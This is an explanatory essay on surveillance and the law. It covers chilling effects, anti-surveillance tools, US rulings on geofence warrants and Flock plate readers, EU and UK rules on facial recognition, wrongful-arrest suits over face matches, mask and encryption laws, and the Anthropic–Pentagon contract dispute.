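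Poll results can also depend more on the wording of a question than on what people would do. Ynetnews' *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (2026) cites a British poll in which about 60% saw facial recognition as "another step toward turning Britain into a surveillance society". "Surveillance society" sounds like a criticism, so the result shows unease, but not how many of these people oppose police use of the technology, let alone how many would avoid a street with a camera. People's reports of their own behavior are similarly uncertain. In a 2020 survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users, 20–45% said they held back in various online activities, but no record of their behavior confirmed this.

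Surveillance can also deter people who approve of it. The students in Xu's study lost little respect for a university that monitored them online, but they became less willing to protest and expected fewer others to join. Little public anger about a government's cameras therefore doesn't mean that the cameras have no effect on political life.

### Who uses protective tools

Some people respond by protecting themselves instead of keeping quiet. Rosso and colleagues (2020) found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users, rose sharply after the Snowden leaks. Switching search engines is easy. Tools that take more effort or spoil a photograph, such as Fawkes, attract fewer regular users, and only a few percent of people in Xinjiang appear to use VPNs. According to Ynetnews, Nick Tidball, whose fashion company Vollebak doesn't make anti-surveillance clothing,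 told The Guardian that such clothing is for now "popular in the countercultural fashion world".

Concern alone doesn't seem to determine who uses these tools. In a small Dutch and American survey from 2022, older people saw corporate surveillance as less of a threat, while younger people didn't want to change their habits because they depended on their phones. Skill may matter too. In a 2024 survey of 484 Turkish users of X, those who felt watched by the government were less willing to speak out, but this link was weaker among people with better online privacy skills. People without such skills may therefore be the most likely to stop speaking out, although the survey doesn't rule out that outspoken people learn more about privacy.

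A tool for evading surveillance can make its users conspicuous if the people police are looking for use it more than everyone else does. In a hypothetical city of a million people, 1,000 organize protests. If 20% of the organizers use a tool that police can detect, and 1% of everyone else does, 200 of the 10,190 users are organizers. That is about one in 51, compared with one in 1,000 for the whole city, so a user is about 20 times as likely as a random resident to be an organizer. Nearly all the users are not organizers, but police may still find the list worth checking. If 10% of everyone else used the tool, only about one user in 500 would be an organizer. Ordinary users therefore make organizers harder to pick out, even if they have nothing to hide themselves.

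## What courts, legislatures and city councils have decided

The law affects both the risk of using a protective tool and the need for one, because it determines whether the tool is legal and when the state may watch people. Other rules limit what police may do after the software reports a match. Several important decisions on these questions date from the second half of 2026, and courts already disagree about how broadly they apply.

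### When the state may watch: phone records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. A judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime and the warrant specifies what police may search. The amendment doesn't restrict an action that isn't a search, so many disputes about surveillance are about what counts as one.

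The Supreme Court used to exclude most tracking from its definition of a search. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), it held that police could follow a car with a radio beeper because anyone can see a car on a public road. Under its "third-party doctrine", people also lost protection for information they voluntarily gave a company, such as a bank. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), however, five justices thought that tracking a car by GPS for 28 days invaded its driver's privacy, even on public roads. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that police conducted a search when they obtained a week of records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had used. Like Bankston and Soltani, the Court reasoned partly from the fact that following someone for a long time used to be difficult and costly.

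In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 29, 2026), the U.S. Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* to much shorter periods. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Security video showed him apparently talking on a phone, but police couldn't identify him. They got a "geofence" warrant, which required Google to provide data on phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery.

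Google had the data from Location History, a feature that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes. Google first gave police an hour of data on 19 users, without names. Police chose nine of them, and Google provided two hours of their movements, including movements outside the circle. Police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

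Six of the nine justices agreed that obtaining this data was a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, reasoned that Location History was more revealing than the records in *Carpenter*. It could place a phone within 20 meters and indicate which floor of a building it was on. Police could also look back at anyone's movements without having suspected that person at the time.

The government argued that two hours of data revealed too little to count. Kagan answered that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that the Fourth Amendment has no grace period. The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to turn the feature on. Kagan replied that Google repeatedly urged people to do so without explaining how closely it would track them, and that almost everything people do on a smartphone involves a similar choice.

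Justice Neil Gorsuch reached the same result by treating the location record as Chatrie's property, like a diary that someone else stores. He criticized the majority's test, asking why tracking a person digitally for two hours should invade their privacy when an officer following them for two hours would not.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent emphasized that the data covered a short time, that the search centered on a public place and that Chatrie had agreed to share his location. Alito also thought the Court should not have taken the case, because its opinion wouldn't affect the outcome. The "good-faith exception" lets courts admit evidence that police obtained by reasonably relying on a warrant, even a defective one. Justice Clarence Thomas joined only the part of the dissent about whether the Court should have taken the case. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the rest and wrote that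 Chatrie had no reasonable expectation of privacy in public movements he had disclosed to Google.

The Court left the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step and whether the good-faith exception applies. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees with Alito that the ruling will probably not help Chatrie, and notes that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid geofence warrant at all. The decision has already influenced other cases. In August a federal judge in Mississippi cited it in ruling against warrants for "tower dumps", which collect data on every phone that connected to a cell tower.

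### Do plate readers conduct searches?

Until recently, American courts almost always held that police need no warrant to search plate-reader records. *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* (Smalley, 2026) describes the most prominent exception, *United States v. Kyle*. A sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County looked up Melisa Kyle's car in Flock's national plate-reader database, mainly because it had a California license plate. He stopped the car, questioned Kyle about the trips in the records, searched the car and found a lot of methamphetamine. On October 1, 2026, Judge Sara Hill ruled that the database search had required a warrant, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

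Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) adds that the deputy entered "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons for the search before he saw any violation. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit against San Jose's cameras, which Reason considers the more typical result.

In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, rejected Hill's reasoning in a case about the transport of a minor for sex. Lewis wrote that the cameras provide only a "snapshot" of a car at one moment on a public road (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). Neither ruling binds other courts.

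*Chatrie* gives both judges something to cite. The table compares the records in the two Supreme Court cases with those in *Kyle*.

| Case | Records | Locations recorded | Precision | Period considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Cell towers | About 101 a day | One-eighth to four square miles | 7 days |
| *Chatrie* | Google Location History | About 720 a day | About 20 meters | 2 hours |
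| *Kyle* | Plate readers | Just over 50 in a month | The camera's position | About a month |

Fewer than two sightings a day are far from a complete record of someone's movements. Kagan also distinguished *Knotts* partly because the beeper had tracked a car only on public roads, while a phone goes into homes and doctors' offices. Both points support Lewis. But Kagan objected to police being able to choose what they want from a database that covers everyone, whether or not they already have a suspect. Police can do the same with Flock's database, though it covers much less of each person's life. The GPS case also makes it hard to argue that people who drive in public give up all privacy, however long the police watch them.

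The judges also disagreed about how much to consider future technology. Hill warned that plate readers could become like a fleet of drones hovering over a city, while Lewis refused to speculate about what Flock might be able to do later. Hill's position has better support, because the Supreme Court wrote in *Carpenter* that its rules must take account of more sophisticated systems already in use or in development. But if the number of sightings matters, the same search could be legal in a town with five cameras and illegal in a city with hundreds, and an officer would have trouble knowing whether a search was legal.

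The next important ruling may come in *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, in which residents challenged the Virginia city's 176 Flock cameras. They lost in January 2026, five months before *Chatrie*. The judge found that cameras at fixed points on public roads don't capture all of a person's movements. Parsi criticizes that decision in *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment*, written on behalf of the advocacy group Secure Justice. The residents have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which in 2021 ruled against a Baltimore program that photographed the city from the air and let police trace people's movements afterward.

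The appeal also describes how officers used Norfolk's cameras, and the reasons they logged included a stolen pet and "protestor identification", according to Crow's Nest's *Norfolk police misused Flock camera system* (2026). Such entries show why a warrant might matter, because an officer would first have to persuade a judge that there was probable cause. They don't determine whether a database query is a search, however.

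### Live facial recognition in Europe

The European Union regulates live facial recognition directly. Since February 2, 2025, its AI Act has banned police from using "real-time" biometric identification in public places except for three purposes:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
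- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

Even then, the country must have passed a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. If refused, they must stop and delete the data. The act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview AI built its collection. None of this applies to systems used only for national security.

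The rules for searching recorded video are looser. Police generally need approval within 48 hours, but not for an initial attempt to identify a suspect from facts linked to a crime, and they can't use the software in an untargeted way. Police need one of the three justifications to identify a protester by camera during a march, but they could record the march and try to identify a suspect from the footage that evening. The rules for recorded video were due to start on August 2, 2026, along with others for "high-risk" systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's Parliament and member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

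Britain has no law specifically about live facial recognition. Police rely on their general powers and must comply with data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. The judges didn't ban the technology, and forces responded by writing more detailed policies. London's police later successfully defended their policy in a judicial review.

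The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, but the cameras have kept spreading. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026) lists Merseyside Police among the forces planning to use them, with Home Office funding. London's scans of several million faces a year, mostly of people police had no reason to suspect, would be hard to fit within the EU's exceptions. British police can search for a much wider range of people than those exceptions allow, and they don't need a judge to approve each deployment.

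### What police may do with a match

Even when a facial recognition scan is lawful, a match doesn't automatically justify an arrest. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio continue a lawsuit against a detective in the city of Florence, writing that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police had jailed Osorio for check fraud after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank.

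Meredith also refused at this stage to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. Many lawsuits against police end when courts grant this immunity, and after this refusal the next detective can't easily claim that the law was unclear.

The judge was ruling on a motion to dismiss, which means assuming that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asking whether they would amount to a violation. The decision therefore doesn't establish what the detective did. The Crow's Nest summary describes the arrest as based "solely" on the match, but that hasn't been proven, and the detective can still try to prove that he had other grounds.

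It is also unclear how much corroboration would be enough. A detective could show the matched photograph to a witness and cite the witness's agreement, but the witness may only repeat the software's mistake, as in the case of Robert Williams in Detroit. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addresses this problem more directly by barring the city's police from arresting anyone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a photo lineup.

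The EU's AI Act similarly bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based only on the output of a live biometric system. For high-risk systems that identify people at a distance, two trained people generally have to confirm each match.

Kentucky already had a model policy for police, from its Justice and Public Safety Cabinet. The policy allows only software that NIST has evaluated, and departments must set a minimum accuracy for every demographic group and keep records of their searches. A minimum accuracy gives limited protection when the culprit isn't in the database. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence's own policy treated matches only as leads, which is a more useful safeguard if officers follow it.

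The consequences for breaking these policies may be slight. Under a 2025 template from the Kentucky League of Cities, a violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Osorio's lawsuit is not subject to that limit because it relies on the Constitution.

Suing a city is harder than suing an officer because the plaintiff generally has to prove that the city's own policies, customs or inadequate training caused the violation. In *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, Burt (2026) describes a wrongful-arrest case in Nevada that depends on such proof. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) makes claims against the city of Jacksonville Beach, Florida, and three law enforcement officials. It alleges that police arrested Robert Dillon, who lives in Fort Myers, because software wrongly identified him as a man who had tried to lure a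 child at a McDonald's.

All these safeguards depend on someone knowing about the match. In *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, police sent store video to a state intelligence group, which searched for the face with Clearview AI. The ACLU of Ohio and other groups told an appeals court that police had improperly hidden their reliance on this search when they applied for a warrant. Judges and defense lawyers can't ask whether there is independent evidence if they don't know that facial recognition produced the suspect's name.

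### Whether people may hide

Florida bans devices that interfere with a license plate's legibility, its "detectability" or the ability to record any of its features, according to Carscoops' *A Legal Plate Sticker That Fools Police AI Cameras*. The ban seems to cover Benn Jordan's sticker, even though people can still read the plate. A driver who used it could go to jail. It is unclear whether legislators had such stickers in mind, and a court might have to decide how broadly the law applies.

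Laws against masks are much older than facial recognition. New York passed one in 1845 after tenant farmers in disguise attacked officials, and many southern states adopted theirs to restrain the Ku Klux Klan. A federal appeals court upheld New York's law in 2004 against a challenge by a Klan group that wanted to march in masks. New York repealed the law during the COVID-19 pandemic, but Nassau County, on Long Island, passed its own ban in 2024, with exceptions for health and religion. Hong Kong banned masks at protests in 2019, and its highest court upheld the ban the following year. Most of the disguises that worked in the trials by Petrelli and colleagues hid the eyes or much of the face, so a law like Hong Kong's makes them illegal at protests.

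Some governments restrict digital tools in similar ways. Russia doesn't generally punish people for using a VPN, but since September 2025 it has treated the use of one in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. It also fines people who deliberately search for material it considers extremist. Chinese police have fined people for using unapproved VPNs. Britain allows VPNs, but the House of Lords voted in January 2026 to bar companies from providing them to children, who can use them to avoid age checks.

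Britain has also tried to weaken encryption. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted cloud backups available to the authorities, reportedly for users worldwide. Apple doesn't hold the keys to backups protected by its strongest setting, so it would have had to change the system to comply. Instead, it withdrew that setting from British users and challenged the order before a tribunal. American officials said in August 2025 that Britain had dropped the demand, but news reports in October described a new order limited to British users.

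People who defend a right to evade surveillance argue first that anonymity is valuable for lawful activity. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that Alabama could not force the NAACP, a civil rights organization, to hand over its membership list, because members could lose their jobs or face violence. In 1995 the Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous election leaflets. A mask at a march or a pseudonym online can serve the same purpose. Some of the experiments on chilling effects suggest that people who expect to be identified may stay silent. Evasion also protects people when surveillance rules fail. For example, a driver who parked near a protest has no other defense against an officer who searches for "protestor identification".

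The argument against protecting anonymity is that it also protects offenders. License plates exist so that a witness, or now a camera, can identify a driver who hits someone and leaves. Klan members wore masks to avoid responsibility for violence. Encryption can hide child abuse images from police with a valid warrant. A government could also argue that if it watches only within legal limits, people have no legitimate reason to defeat the cameras.

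That last argument is weak wherever the limits are missing or poorly enforced, as in many of the places described here. Where limits are enforced, the balance depends on what the tool hides and whether police with good grounds can get it another way. An officer who suspects a masked marcher of a crime can stop that person, so a ban on all masks punishes many people for the sake of a few. A plate sticker is harder to defend because driving already requires a license, and after a hit-and-run the missing record might be the only evidence. But a law could punish drivers who obscure a plate to commit a crime without also threatening a researcher who tests how the cameras work. Encryption allows less compromise. If Apple gave police a way into its encrypted backups, criminals and foreign governments could try to use it too, and everyone's backups would be less secure, not only those of suspects.

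### City councils and company contracts

Residents who lose in court can still ask their city to remove the cameras. More than 100 local governments have paused or ended contracts with Flock, according to a count by the DeFlock mapping project that Crow's Nest cites. Menomonie, Wisconsin, for example, cut the cameras from its budget. *As Flock surveillance spreads, Virginia communities push back* (Falayi, 2026) describes opposition in places from Norfolk to the small town of Elkton.

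A city council can refuse to pay for license plate cameras without deciding whether a database query is a search, and it can act much faster than an appeals court. But Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground Over Flock Safety’s License Plate Camera* cites an advocacy group's estimate that Flock operates in more than 5,000 cities and towns. If the two counts are comparable, the cancellations amount to roughly 2% of the network. Some cities are moving toward more surveillance. The council of Bossier City, Louisiana, for example, is considering giving police direct access to cameras that belong to businesses.

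A vendor can also limit how customers use its product. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which used Anthropic's Claude models under a contract worth up to $200 million, demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department said that it did not intend to conduct such surveillance, that the law already restricted it and that a supplier shouldn't decide how the military uses a product.

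Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement on February 26 that the law had not kept up with AI. He wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Even if each purchase is legal, combining the records removes the practical obscurity they had while scattered.

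The following day President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to provide models for classified work. After criticism, it added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. In the first rulings, a federal judge in California blocked the government's measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation.

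The dispute shows that a contract gives the public limited protection. The people whose data the models might analyze are not parties to it and usually can't enforce it. The customer can look for a different supplier, as the Defense Department did. Outsiders have little chance to check how anyone uses a model on a classified network. Still, Anthropic's refusal made the government state publicly what it wanted, and public criticism then led a competitor to tighten its terms.

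### When police or vendors change the method

Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it finished moving Location History from its own servers to users' phones, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. That change stopped the practice nearly a year before the Supreme Court ruled on it. It also protects people more completely than the ruling does, because police can't get the data from Google even with a valid warrant.

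*Chatrie* still matters because many other apps collect locations. The digital rights group EFF points out that police can also buy such data from brokers or request tower dumps. Kagan's opinion concerns police who required a company to hand over records but doesn't settle whether buying similar records is a search. If courts decide it isn't, an agency could buy much of the data it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

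Rules that name a particular technique are the easiest to avoid. A ban on facial recognition doesn't stop police from following people by their clothes and build, and the EU's strictest limits apply only to live video. A city that cancels its plate readers may still have police drones or access to private cameras. Local limits are also weak when agencies share data. Sanders describes how authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras across the country in May 2025, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had a self-administered abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared for her life and that officers were trying to get her to a hospital.

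Even a rule that clearly applies needs someone to enforce it. Crow's Nest cites a report that immigration officers scan cars at random with plate readers, against their own department's privacy rules. Excluding evidence, as Hill did, helps only people charged with a crime, and the good-faith exception often allows the evidence anyway. Someone whose movements an officer looked up out of curiosity will probably never find out about it.

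A rule about what information police obtain, or how they use it, is harder to avoid by changing vendors. If police needed a warrant to get records of a month of someone's movements from any source, it wouldn't matter whether the records came from Flock, a phone company or a data broker. Meredith's rule already works this way for arrests. A detective who switches to another face recognizer, or to software that matches clothing, still needs evidence that doesn't come from the software.
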